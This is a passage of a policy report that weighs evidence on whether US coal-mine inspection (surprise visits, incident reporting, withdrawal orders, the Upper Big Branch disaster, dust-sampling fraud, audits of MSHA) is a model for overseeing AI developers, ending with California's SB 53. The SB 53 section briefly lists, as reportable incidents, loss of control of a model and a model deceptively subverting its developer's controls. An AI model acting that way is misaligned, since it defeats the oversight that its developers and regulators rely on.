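A bigger problem for the second premise is that operators began to improve before inspections became frequent. Government investigators found that two of the Bureau's districts carried out only about a quarter of the required inspections in 1970. Operators were already installing more bolts by then. They may have been preparing for inspections they knew were coming, responding to the new standards, or reacting to the Farmington explosion. Only the first would be an effect of inspection, and it would show only that operators responded to the prospect of being inspected.

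### Death rates before and after the laws

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, used an interrupted time series to compare trends in the national death rate before and after the federal laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969. In their analysis, the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate, but the law of 1952 did not.

The 1952 result is easy to understand, since that law exempted small mines and set no fines for breaking safety standards. The 1941 result is harder to explain, because that law let inspectors into mines but gave them no rules to enforce. Perhaps operators fixed hazards once an outsider had seen them. In 1946, President Truman also took over the mines during a strike and briefly made a federal safety code compulsory, and the code then became part of the union's contract. We can't use national death rates to separate the effects of these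 events from the effect of the 1941 law.

The same difficulty applies to the 1969 law. Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, object that studies of this kind do not measure enforcement directly, and that they credit the law with any improvement that continues or speeds up after it passes.

The size of the effect also depends on what would have happened without the law. If the death rate would have stayed where it was, whatever changed around 1970 caused the entire fall of 118 deaths per 100,000 miners by 1975–1979. If the rate would instead have returned to its pre-1950 trend, the change caused a fall of only 48 per 100,000, about two-fifths of the total.

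*Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) also found no decline in the death rate of underground miners from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980. It then found a rise in the early 1980s, when the government loosened its rules and employed fewer inspectors. The rise is useful evidence that regulation had reduced deaths, because better machines and the closing of small mines would not have reversed at the same time. But the data end in 1981, so the rise covers a year or two at most, and death rates can change that much by chance.

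Henderson reached the opposite conclusion about the Coal Act. He used earlier data to predict the death rates for 1970 to 1973 and compared them with the actual rates. By this test, the act had no effect on deaths, although it made coal more expensive to produce. But the data stop too early to settle the matter, because inspectors were still scarce in 1970, the canopy rule had barely taken effect by 1973, and the average death rate in 1975–1979 was only about half that of 1970–1974.

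The Coal Act as a whole probably caused a large part of the fall in deaths during the 1970s. The death rate had stayed about the same for twenty years, it began to fall when the law took effect, and the accidents that declined most were those that enforcement could prevent. Nobody has produced a reliable figure for the law's share, and any such figure would include the effect of the standards as well as the inspections.

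### Whether more inspections make mines safer

Researchers can better estimate the effect of inspections by comparing mines that had more of them with mines that had fewer. In *Government regulation of occupational safety*, Boden (1985) analyzed accident rates at 535 underground coal mines from 1973 to 1975 and estimated that 25 percent more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13 percent and disabling accidents by 18 percent.

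These effects are large, but they come from a statistical model, not an experiment. Inspectors may have spent more time at mines they considered dangerous, which would make inspections look less useful than they were. Mines with more inspections could also have been safer for reasons the model left out. The accident reports of the time were poor, as Morantz notes, which makes the figure for disabling accidents less reliable than the one for deaths.

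By contrast, *Data Mining Mining Data* found little evidence that MSHA enforcement reduced injuries. Kniesner and Leeth used quarterly records of inspections, penalties, injuries and hours worked at underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997. They ran more than 200 versions of their analysis, changing the measure of injuries, the measure of enforcement and the statistical method. Although they deliberately searched for the version most favorable to MSHA, only one showed a clear reduction in injuries while meeting their other criteria.

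One difficulty for Kniesner and Leeth was that injuries lead to inspections. If a miner gets hurt and MSHA sends more inspectors, the data will show many inspections at a mine with many injuries. They found no reduction in injuries when they looked at a mine's own inspections, and they blamed this problem. So they also looked at enforcement at other mines in the same MSHA district. That enforcement might frighten a manager into fixing hazards, but accidents at the manager's own mine are less likely to cause it.

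Their one favorable result came from this second approach. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in inspections that led to fines would reduce injuries by 2.5 percent, and a 10 percent increase in inspections that led to withdrawal orders would reduce them by 1.6 percent. If both rose by 25 percent, injuries would fall by roughly 10 percent, more than half of Boden's estimate for disabling accidents. But a researcher who runs 200 analyses should expect some favorable results by chance, so this one is weak evidence that inspections work.

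The other results are not strong evidence that inspections fail, either. Every regression that Kniesner and Leeth discuss failed a standard check on whether the method had separated the effects of enforcement from its causes, though they consider the check too strict for a model as large as theirs. They also excluded contractors and inspections for health hazards such as dust.

### Marginal and total effects

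Boden's findings and those of Kniesner and Leeth could both be right, because they cover different periods. In the early 1970s the inspection regime was new and short of inspectors. From 1983 to 1997, the average operating underground mine had 4.6 safety inspections a quarter, including spot inspections. Adding inspections could save many lives when mines are rarely inspected, even if it saves hardly any when they are already inspected often.

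The marginal effect of inspection is what changes when a mine gets a little more or less of it, while the total effect is what would change if there were no inspections at all.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a mine's death rate per 100,000 miners depends on its number of inspections a year, *n*, like this:

death rate = 50 + 100 × *e*^(−*n*/2)

The death rate is 150 with no inspections and 63.5 with four a year. Increasing inspections by 25 percent, from four to five, lowers the rate by 8 percent, to 58.2. With 18 inspections a year, roughly the average in Kniesner and Leeth's data, the rate is almost exactly 50. A 25 percent increase from there would make no visible difference, even though inspection as a whole would be preventing two-thirds of deaths.

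Kniesner and Leeth suggested that more enforcement might do little when a mine starts with very little of it or with a great deal. They mostly didn't find this pattern in their data, so diminishing returns are a plausible but unproven explanation for why the two studies differ. Their data also include no coal mines outside the inspection system, so they can't be used to estimate what would happen if MSHA stopped inspecting.

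For AI developers, the total effect of inspection matters more than the marginal effect, because a government would be introducing regular inspections rather than adding to existing ones. Studies of marginal effects are more useful for deciding how many inspections are enough. If coal is a guide, introducing some inspections may help much more than increasing them from four a year to eight.

### Disasters, large fines and unions

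Operators can also improve safety without more inspections. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied what happened at underground mines in the same state after each of five disasters between 2001 and 2010, excluding the disaster mines themselves. They reasoned that a nearby disaster makes managers expect more public anger, lawsuits or penalties if their own mine has an accident.

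In the second year after a disaster, the death rate at the other mines was 80 percent lower than average and the rate of less severe accidents was 18 percent lower. Coal output per hour fell by 11 percent, which suggests that mines put more of their effort into safety. The number of managers also rose, according to state figures. Yet Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no sign that MSHA had inspected these mines more closely.

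The 80 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because only 295 people died in underground coal mines during the almost fifteen years the study covers, and two of the five disasters were in West Virginia. The result also doesn't mean that mines would be safe without inspectors. All of these mines still had regular inspections, and managers may have feared a disaster partly because of what MSHA would do to them afterward.

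After a single miner died, by contrast, MSHA inspected that mine more. Less severe accidents fell by 14 percent, but fatal and permanently disabling accidents didn't change significantly. Those accidents are so rare at any one mine that a study could easily miss a real improvement. Still, this is another case where extra inspections at an already inspected mine had no clear effect on the worst accidents. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also found no measurable change in severe accidents after the MINER Act of 2006.

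Evidence about fines is mixed. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977), which appears to be an earlier version of Boden's work, found that inspections reduced deaths and injuries after the Coal Act but that fines had a negligible effect. Fines were still small in the period Kniesner and Leeth studied, when the average citation cost an operator $184 in 2002 prices.

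Li (2020), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, studied the much larger fines for flagrant violations. After a mine received one, its injuries fell by 20 percent and its productivity by 6 percent. Some of the fall in injuries might have happened anyway, because mines often receive these fines after an unusually bad period. If the fines caused the fall, the result suggests that a penalty must be large to change how managers run a mine.

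Unions may explain some of the differences in safety between mines in recent decades. In Morantz's comparison of mines from 1993 to 2010, union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The differences were especially large at bigger mines. The comparison accounted for geology, size and mining method, but miners don't unionize at random, so union mines may have been safer for other reasons.

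Even if unions caused the whole difference, it would be hard to separate their effect from that of inspection, because inspectors have more help at union mines than at nonunion ones. Union safety committees accompany inspectors, track disputes over citations and make their own inspections. Under the union's contract with large coal operators, a committee can also shut down a hazardous part of a mine.

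### What extra safety costs

All three studies that compared costs with benefits concluded that a little more safety costs more than it is worth. Li put the lost productivity after a flagrant violation at 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the extra safety after a disaster at $1.93 per hour worked, of which $1.69 was for the lower risk of death and $0.24 for the lower risk of less severe accidents. To make up for the lost output, mines would have had to spend $4.84 per hour on extra workers, or 2.51 times the value of the added safety.

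That ratio depends heavily on the value given to a life. Gowrisankaran and colleagues use $6.5 million, and the benefit would equal the cost at almost $18 million. Their total also leaves out permanently disabling injuries. But the assumptions would have to change a lot to reverse the conclusion.

Kniesner and Leeth's estimate is much less reliable. From their most favorable result, they calculated that MSHA would need 3,584 more inspections to prevent one injury. The inspectors' time alone would cost $463,966, compared with a benefit of $219,443. Preventing one death would cost about $101 million.

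This calculation appears to confuse injuries per mine with total injuries. The regression predicts injuries at each mine, and the 3,584 inspections are spread over 572 mines, so they would prevent one injury at each mine, or 572 in total. That is about six inspections per injury prevented.

The sample's totals, 252,411 inspections and 92,201 injuries, give a similar result. By Kniesner and Leeth's favorable estimate, 1 percent more inspections (2,524) would mean 0.41 percent fewer injuries (378), or one fewer for about every seven inspections. MSHA's average cost per inspection in 1997 was $1,478, so each prevented injury would cost the agency about $10,000, far less than the benefit they assumed. Operators would have costs too, and the favorable estimate may be a fluke, but accepting it would support increasing inspections rather than cutting them.

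Kniesner and Leeth then proposed moving $27.5 million, a quarter of MSHA's coal enforcement budget, to programs such as heart disease screening and defibrillators at work. Using a published estimate of $40 per year of life saved, they calculated a gain of almost 700,000 years. Coal mining employed about 71,000 people in 2000, so a single year's spending would have to give each of them nearly ten more years of life. The first few defibrillators at a mine might save years of life at that price, but the next thousand would cost more per year saved.

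The general point behind the proposal is still reasonable. If one more inspection has little effect, miners may gain more from spending the money on something else.

### The case for repealing the Mine Act

Ruffennach (2002) went further in *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?* and suggested repealing the Mine Act. Ruffennach is a lawyer who advises mining companies, and the paper's publisher, the Cato Institute, is a libertarian think tank. Good evidence supports parts of the argument, so it deserves an answer on its merits.

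Ruffennach saw no reliable evidence that the 1977 act had made mines safer. Operators already had reasons to prevent accidents, particularly because miners demand higher wages for dangerous work. In this view, federal regulation could even do harm. A manager who has to satisfy an inspector may focus on the rules and neglect hazards that no rule covers. Miners may be less careful if they think the government is watching out for them, and the threat of fines discourages cooperation.

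Henderson had worked out the economic theory behind this position. The theory assumes that workers and employers both know the risks, that workers can choose among many employers, and that protecting many miners costs no less per person than protecting one. Under those conditions, whichever side can prevent accidents more cheaply will agree to pay for accidents. That side will spend on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm, so an outside regulator could only make things worse.

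Later studies partly support this view. Kniesner and Leeth found little benefit from extra enforcement, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that operators improved safety on their own when accidents became more costly. Much of the fall in deaths also came before the 1977 Mine Act, so Ruffennach's narrow claim about the act is hard to refute. In coal, the act mostly continued a system that had existed since 1969.

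The case for repeal is much weaker, because it would require evidence about the total effect of inspection. Miners could demand higher wages for dangerous work in the 1950s and 1960s too, but their death rate stayed almost the same for twenty years. During roughly the same period, 1948 to 1968, the death rate in all US industry fell by 36 percent, according to Mark. Mine operators knew how to prevent many roof falls but often didn't until the law required it.

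The theory's assumptions also fit coal mining badly. A miner can't easily judge the risk of an explosion before taking a job. One ventilation system protects everyone underground, so miners can't each buy the amount of safety they want. The long stagnation before 1969 suggests that these problems mattered, although Henderson, who discussed similar problems, thought they made only a weak case for regulation.

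Ruffennach also thought the act had probably slowed the historic trend toward safer mines. The death rate fell by an average of about 3.3 percent a year between 1975–1979 and 1995–1999, compared with 1.8 percent a year before the long stagnation. Deaths might have fallen even faster without the act, but these figures are not evidence of that.

### Inspections in other industries

Most workplaces other than coal mines get few inspections, so researchers can compare those that were inspected with those that weren't. This comparison comes closer to measuring the total effect of inspection than anything in the coal data.

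The best evidence of this kind comes from a study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) of California workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections. Random selection avoids the problem Kniesner and Leeth faced, because accidents don't prompt the inspections. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report that the study found a lower injury rate and no loss of sales or employment. The two coal studies found a loss of productivity. The results may differ because the first inspection of an ordinary workplace uncovers problems that are cheap to fix.

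*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined the California study with eleven others. Inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (relative risk 0.75, 95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.97), but the true average reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 43 percent.

The results also varied widely. The reviewers estimated that more than 99 percent of the variation between studies came from real differences between them rather than chance. The studies covered trucking companies, factories and coal mines in several countries, and defined inspections and injuries differently, so their average is a poor prediction for any particular industry. The two most recent studies gave a smaller reduction, of 11 percent.

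Most of the twelve studies were observational, and the reviewers didn't grade their quality. Boden's study of coal mines is one of the twelve, so the review is not fully independent of the coal evidence. The review is still some evidence against the view that inspections never work. But it covered injuries, and an inspection that prevents cuts and falls may do nothing to prevent an explosion.

### Surprise and reporting on their own

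The evidence is weakest for unannounced inspection and compulsory reporting, the two measures singled out in the premise. None of these studies tested whether compulsory reporting prevented accidents. Most used operators' reports to count injuries, so fuller reporting after an inspection could hide a real improvement in safety.

There is slightly more evidence on penalties and orders. In Kniesner and Leeth's favorable result, one additional inspection per mine that led to a withdrawal order prevented about eight times as many injuries as one that led to a fine. Schubert and colleagues cite studies from other industries in which only high penalties worked, and in which inspections did more good when they led to an order. The effect of inspections may therefore depend on the sanctions behind them, which a count of visits doesn't measure.

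No study found for this report separates the effect of surprise inspections from the effects of inspection frequency and sanctions. Surprise could matter if miners take some precautions only when watched. When machines began to load coal, the Bureau of Mines found that crews often stopped using safety posts, or used them "only when an official is present". The official may have been a company foreman, but miners who behaved this way for a foreman would presumably have done so for an inspector too.

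The ban on advance notice applies to every mine, so researchers have no mines with announced regular inspections to compare against. To run a proper experiment, MSHA would have to warn a random sample of mines that inspectors were coming, which is a crime under the Mine Act.

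## Where mine inspection failed

The third premise is that inspection worked because of features such as surprise, complete coverage, prompt reports and the power to order people out. No experiment separates these features, so the best evidence comes from places where some of them were missing. If the premise is right, miners there should have been less safe. These cases can also show conditions that the premise leaves out.

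### A mine that inspectors visited often

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and seriously injured two. It was the deadliest US coal mine disaster in nearly forty years. Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, operated the mine.

MSHA inspected the mine often. In an internal review, MSHA (2012) counted 6 regular inspections and 46 spot inspections in the 18 months before the explosion. Its staff spent 2,682 hours at the mine and cited 684 violations, for which it proposed more than $1.3 million in fines. One inspector was underground on the day of the explosion, about four miles from where it began, but left before it happened.

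Inspectors also had plenty of evidence that the mine was badly run. In 2009 they issued 50 citations and orders for unwarrantable failures, compared with 29 in the previous nine years combined. Upper Big Branch was a longwall mine, where a machine called a shearer cuts coal along a wide face. In the six months before the explosion, inspectors found unwarrantable failures there at more than nine times the average hourly rate for other longwall mines.

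MSHA concluded that the explosion began when the shearer ignited methane. A roof fall had restricted the airflow that should have carried the gas away. The burning methane set off a small explosion, which ignited coal dust. The dust explosion spread through the mine because the operator had not applied enough rock dust to stop it.

### Warnings, hidden records and silent miners

When inspectors arrived, guards announced them and dispatchers warned the miners underground. Miners then spread rock dust where the inspectors were heading, or redirected air there from other parts of the mine. If they couldn't fix a hazard in time, the foreman sometimes stopped production, so inspectors never saw the section operating.

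Two MSHA inspectors told the internal review team that they had heard guards announce their presence, and five suspected that someone was warning miners underground. One heard "MSHA on property" over a radio, and he and a colleague told a guard to stop. None of these inspectors issued a citation. MSHA had never spelled out for inspectors which actions by an operator counted as advance notice.

Inspectors elsewhere also rarely cited operators for giving warning of an inspection. MSHA issued eleven such citations nationwide in the five years before the explosion. In as many as ten of them, someone had explicitly told the operator not to give one. Doran and Lopez credited aggressive enforcement with the long decline in these violations, but part of the decline may be due to inspectors not writing citations.

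The company also kept two sets of books. Operators must record hazards in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. Massey recorded some hazards only in a separate production book, which it didn't show to inspectors or miners. An MSHA official quoted by Safety+Health said a second book is legal as long as the hazards are also recorded in the official one.

Accident reports were unreliable too. After an audit, MSHA revised the mine's 2009 rate of injuries with lost or restricted workdays upward by 76 percent. Investigators also found that the operator had not immediately reported three roof falls, a flood and a methane ignition, which the law requires. An ignition that hurts nobody is an especially useful near miss to report, because the same thing could happen again with more gas.

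Miners could have reported conditions underground to MSHA, but the agency received no safety complaints about them for about four years before the explosion. Miners testified that they feared retaliation. When a foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the company's president threatening to get rid of the whole crew.

At Upper Big Branch, the operator had undermined surprise inspections, accident reporting and the miners' right to complain. This fits the third premise, although a single disaster can't show how much each of the three mattered. Other operators may have done the same things without an explosion, and nobody investigates those mines as closely.

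### Hazards that the operator could not hide

MSHA's reviewers found no evidence that the agency's own staff had caused the explosion. The Secretary of Labor had also asked for an outside assessment from four experts, including Morantz. The Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) accepted that the operator was to blame, but asked whether better enforcement could have prevented the disaster. The panel considered each stage of the explosion:

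| Stage | Missing precaution | What inspectors could have done, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The shearer ignites methane | Sharp cutting bits and working water sprays | Little, because bits and sprays can fail soon after an inspection |
| Enough methane collects to explode | Extra roof supports, which would probably have prevented the roof fall | Noticed the missing supports on any of four visits |
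| Coal dust spreads the explosion | Enough rock dust | Made the operator treat the dust or stop mining |

The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The operator couldn't hide the coal dust that lay throughout the mine or a whole row of missing roof supports. Inspectors passed through the area with the missing supports four times after MSHA approved the plan requiring them, but never cited the violation.

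Inspectors missed other evidence too. Some followed an outdated procedure for sampling dust and left out newly mined areas. In older areas, MSHA told them to judge the rock dust by eye, although studies had found this unreliable. They made little use even of the official examination book, in which hundreds of entries from the last four months showed how long hazards had gone uncorrected.

Inspectors also left out some part of the mine during the regular inspections, and in the last one before the disaster they missed areas that the explosion later passed through.

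Inexperience explains some of these failures. MSHA had lost many experienced inspectors to budget cuts before 2006. All but one of the lead inspectors for regular inspections at Upper Big Branch had joined the agency after the 2006 disasters, and the most experienced had been there for 52 months. They were supposed to follow more than 4,500 pages of instructions. MSHA also lost knowledge it had gained about the mine. After methane burst through the floor in 2004, MSHA specialists recommended ways to control the gas, but the mine's ventilation plan never included them. By 2009 the managers who remembered the event had changed jobs.

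The panel knew in hindsight which supports and which dust had mattered, while an inspector may have to check several hundred items during one inspection. The panel acknowledged this, and called mine inspection a job at which few people could fully succeed. It suggested reconsidering whether every underground mine needs an inspection each quarter, since inspectors might do more good by concentrating on dangerous mines. But Upper Big Branch was already inspected far more often than the minimum, so extra visits alone would not have solved the problem.

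The third premise is therefore incomplete, because even inspectors who arrive without warning need enough experience to recognize a serious hazard and enough time to follow it up.

Reviews of five earlier mine disasters, going back to 2001, had found many of the same failings at MSHA. The six disasters together killed 70 miners, according to WGBH's *Report Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012). WGBH noted that Main, the head of MSHA, addressed none of the agency's failures in his statement on the panel's findings. MSHA did, however, split the overstretched district in two, begin training for supervisors and give inspectors software to flag the most serious violations.

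### Sanctions that did not change the company

MSHA warned Upper Big Branch in December 2007 that it might have a pattern of violations, which could have led to repeated withdrawal orders. The mine had to cut its rate of significant and substantial violations by 30 percent in the next quarter. It cut the rate by 51 percent and escaped the sanction.

A computer error left eight citations out of the screening that covered the two years to August 2009. Without the error, the mine would probably have been back on the list of potential offenders. MSHA discovered the error seven days after the explosion.

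The error may have made less difference than it seems, because the mine would probably have received another warning and another chance to improve. Congress created the full sanction in 1977, but MSHA did not use it against any mine until April 2011.

The district office also failed to use other powers. Eight violations of the ventilation plan met MSHA's criteria for review as flagrant violations, but nobody in the district reviewed them. MSHA proposed a little over $240,000 in fines for the eight, but could have proposed up to $1.76 million if they had been deemed flagrant. For six violations, including three of those eight, the district should have investigated whether managers had knowingly broken the rules, but it didn't have the staff.

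In 2009, inspectors issued 49 withdrawal orders for unwarrantable failures at the mine. Each order stopped work in the affected area until the company fixed the violation. The orders may have protected miners from particular hazards, but they didn't make the company run the mine safely.

The heaviest punishments came after the explosion. In October 2011 a jury found the mine's head of security, Hughie Elbert Stover, guilty of lying to MSHA. He had testified that Massey prohibited guards from warning of inspections, although he himself had told them to give warnings. Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, was convicted in December 2015 of conspiring to willfully violate safety standards. The conviction was only for a misdemeanor, and the jury cleared him of two felony counts, according to PBS's *Ex-coal chief gets one year prison term for mine explosion* (2016). The Department of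 Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison* gives his sentence as a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, which was the maximum.

Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed to a $209 million settlement in December 2011. That is about 160 times the fines MSHA proposed for violations at Upper Big Branch in the 18 months before the explosion. A company that expected to avoid a disaster would have had only the much smaller fines to worry about.

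### Impact inspections

After the explosion, MSHA began what it calls impact inspections. It sends a team of experienced inspectors to a mine with a poor record or a particular problem, which gives the operator less chance to hide violations.

From April to August 2010, inspection teams visited 111 mines of all kinds and found 2,660 violations, or about 24 per mine. *MSHA Begins to Fill Gaps Exposed by Tragedy* (Madia 2010) reports that 45 percent of these were significant and substantial, and that all but three mines had at least one violation that serious. Conditions at some mines had worsened by the time inspectors returned. By the end of 2011, MSHA had carried out 387 impact inspections and found almost 7,700 violations.

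These numbers don't describe a typical mine, because MSHA chose mines where it expected trouble. They also can't show how much the surprise contributed, since impact inspections also bring a larger and more experienced team. But the law already required regular inspections at these mines. Either the regular inspectors had missed many violations, or operators had let new ones develop soon after those inspections.

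A count of violations doesn't measure safety. To find out whether MSHA's impact inspections prevent injuries, researchers would need to compare the inspected mines with similar mines that didn't receive these inspections.

### Black lung and the operators' own samples

Black lung develops over years of breathing dust, so an operator has no sudden event to report within 15 minutes. A miner may not feel ill until long after the exposure, so preventing the disease requires someone to measure the dust.

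Inspectors take dust samples, but they can be present for only a few shifts. If a mine works 500 shifts a year and inspectors sample five each quarter, they measure 4 percent of the shifts. The government has therefore relied largely on samples that operators take themselves. Operators whose samples show too much dust have to spend money controlling it, which gives them a reason to cheat.

Lilly, the former foreman, described managers putting dust monitors in fresh air. The Department of Justice's *Mine Owner and Foreman Sentenced Prison Dust Sampling Fraud* reports that the owner of D&H Mining and a foreman pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit dust-sampling fraud. The owner received three months in prison and paid an $80,000 fine, and the foreman received three years' probation. The company also admitted willfully letting miners install roof bolts in return air, which has already passed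 through the working areas and can carry dust from them.

Court cases cover only the frauds that someone discovered, so we can't use them to estimate how common cheating is. Surprise inspections are a weak defense against it because an inspector can check that a monitor is in the right place that day, but can't measure the air on earlier shifts when nobody from MSHA was there.

Operators could also avoid stricter limits without faking any samples. The usual limit at the time of the Upper Big Branch explosion was 2 milligrams of dust per cubic meter of air. MSHA set a lower limit where the dust contained a lot of silica, a mineral in the surrounding rock that is especially harmful to the lungs. But it attached each limit to a particular set of mining equipment, so when the company replaced a cutting machine, the set got a new designation and MSHA let the limit go back to 2 milligrams. MSHA's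 district office also allowed long delays in reducing dust after samples showed that miners were breathing too much of it.

Black lung became much less common in the decades after the Coal Act limited dust, but it has since returned. In 2018, researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reported that about one in five miners in central Appalachia with at least 25 years' experience had the disease, compared with around a third of long-serving underground miners in the early 1970s.

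Besides false samples, another cause is probably silica dust. Miners breathe more of it as the thicker coal seams run out and they cut more of the surrounding rock. MSHA adopted a stricter silica limit in 2024, but a federal appeals court put it on hold in April 2025, days before coal operators had to comply.

The return of black lung is a serious problem for the third premise. The same agency inspected the same mines under the same ban on advance notice, yet the disease came back while the rate of fatal accidents stayed far below its 1969 level. For a slow harm like this, the inspectorate needs measurements the operator can't manipulate and limits it can't reset, besides frequent surprise inspections.

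After Upper Big Branch, the panel proposed that operators take over more of the monitoring of air and dust, so that inspectors would have time for harder problems. It added that MSHA would have to make sure the data were accurate and timely, which the history of dust sampling suggests would be difficult.

### Inspections that MSHA did not complete

Complete coverage also depends on MSHA doing the inspections it reports. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 required inspections at mines of all kinds in fiscal 2018 through 2021:

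| Reason | Inspections not completed |
|---|---|
| MSHA counted a visit to an idle mine instead | 982 |
| Inspectors recorded the wrong type of activity | 598 |
| Nobody inspected the mine or made an idle visit that could count | 9 |

MSHA reported completing 100 percent of its inspections in fiscal 2019 and 2020. For 2021 it reported completing 99.71 percent and missing one inspection. The 2021 figures are inconsistent, because missing one inspection out of more than 12,000 would give a completion rate of about 99.99 percent.

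The ban on advance notice helps explain the idle visits. An inspector can't call ahead to ask whether a mine will be open, so some arrive to find nobody working. MSHA argued that such a visit is an attempted inspection and can replace a real one. The auditors replied that the law requires an inspection of the entire mine, and nobody has done one. The auditors have the better argument about what MSHA should report to Congress. The danger to miners depends on whether the mine reopened before the next inspection.

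The 1,589 inspections are about 2 percent of the 78,598 that the auditors analyzed, so MSHA came close to complete coverage. But the true number could be higher, because more than 9,000 mines had changed official status and the auditors couldn't test them.

MSHA doesn't have to inspect mines that it lists as new, temporarily idle or abandoned. Some of these mines were operating, and regular inspections couldn't protect their miners if MSHA didn't know they were at work. At one "abandoned" mine, a conveyor belt caught a worker's arm, and the worker died a week later. At another, an excavator's bucket struck and killed a worker.

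MSHA generally agreed with the auditors' 11 recommendations, though it denied using activity codes to eliminate required inspections. The auditors thought MSHA's response lacked a clear plan. They had found many of the same problems in 2011, when they also concluded that MSHA was overstating its completion rate.

Someone outside MSHA has to check the agency's own records, just as MSHA checks those of mine operators. Without the auditors, Congress would have kept believing that MSHA was completing almost every inspection.

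### Emergency response and fewer staff

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Despite Past Success, MSHA's Mine Emergency Response Preparedness Hampered by Persistent Issues* (2026), published on April 30, found further gaps. MSHA's database had no investigation information for about 1,930 of the more than 3,650 accidents in fiscal years 2018 through 2023. However, state agencies and unions generally praised MSHA's past work in emergencies.

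About 120 of these accidents were fatal, and MSHA couldn't produce the required investigation documents for more than 75 of them. It may have investigated some of these deaths without keeping proper records, but the missing documents still make it harder to learn from the accidents. Without an investigation, reporting an accident within 15 minutes can still help rescuers, but it does much less to prevent the next accident.

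The auditors also found that inspectors had issued ten withdrawal orders by phone when the law required them to be at the mine. These orders give MSHA control over the operator's rescue and recovery plans. If an inspector issues one from far away, the operator may have to stop a rescue already under way. An independent review had raised the same concern after the Crandall Canyon disaster of 2007. During the audit, MSHA told its staff by email not to issue such orders by phone.

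MSHA agreed with all but two of the recommendations. It had already updated its national emergency guidelines in January 2025, for the first time since 2010. But six of nine recommendations from a 2017 audit of emergency plans were still unresolved in August 2025.

Money is part of the problem. MSHA's leaders told the auditors that they had taken resources from required inspections and accident investigations to maintain rescue equipment. They had also blamed a lack of funds for not inspecting operating mines in the Pacific territories. But the auditors pointed out that MSHA had spent an estimated $9.5 million on buildings for relocating emergency staff and equipment, and never completed the move. MSHA replied that it had found other uses for some of the space, but provided no documents to support this.

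The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut 46 enforcement positions. MSHA could still complete the required inspections with a smaller staff, as it tried to do before 2006, by having specialists and special investigators help. At Upper Big Branch, using them this way left inspectors with less technical help, and managers were not investigated. A new inspector needs about two years of training, so MSHA could not quickly replace the experienced staff it lost.

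## What AI laws and bills already provide

The fourth premise of the argument is that the features of mine inspection already exist at AI developers, or that a government could create them there. A few laws now give governments such powers, and lawmakers have proposed many more. The main questions about each are who may inspect the company, what it must report and how quickly, who may order it to stop, and which employees can safely speak up.

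As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so every federal bill described below is only a proposal.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law's basic duties apply to every developer above the training threshold of 10^26 operations, and stricter duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

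A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outsiders and protects its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarizes a catastrophic risk as one of injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The company writes its own framework, but the law requires the company to follow it. Violating the framework or failing to report an incident can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

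Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Kodama and Chen list four kinds:

- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk that comes true
- unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls

The last kind requires no injury, so it is the closest thing in SB 53 to a reportable near miss. But it excludes what a model does in a test designed to bring out deception. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The ordinary deadline in SB 53 is 15 days, which is 1,440 times the 15 minutes a mine operator has to report an accident.

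Large developers also send the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. This gives the state some information even when nothing has gone wrong, though the company decides what the assessment covers.

SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a developer's offices, test its models or order it to stop work. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told a hearing that after amendments the attorney general would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations", according to a CalMatters transcript. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends the legislature recommended changes to the law each year. By contrast, MSHA can write new safety standards without waiting for Congress.

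Protection from retaliation depends on an employee's job and what they report. California protects staff who assess or manage risk if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about company activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It similarly protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, which can include a company's failure to follow its own framework. An engineer outside the risk team who reports a danger that breaks no law might have neither protection. A miner's written complaint can oblige MSHA to inspect, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

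Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that because developers have much of the technical expertise, the state should let them design their own safety practices and then check their claims. It also argues that California must do more to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Critics think the legislature conceded too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

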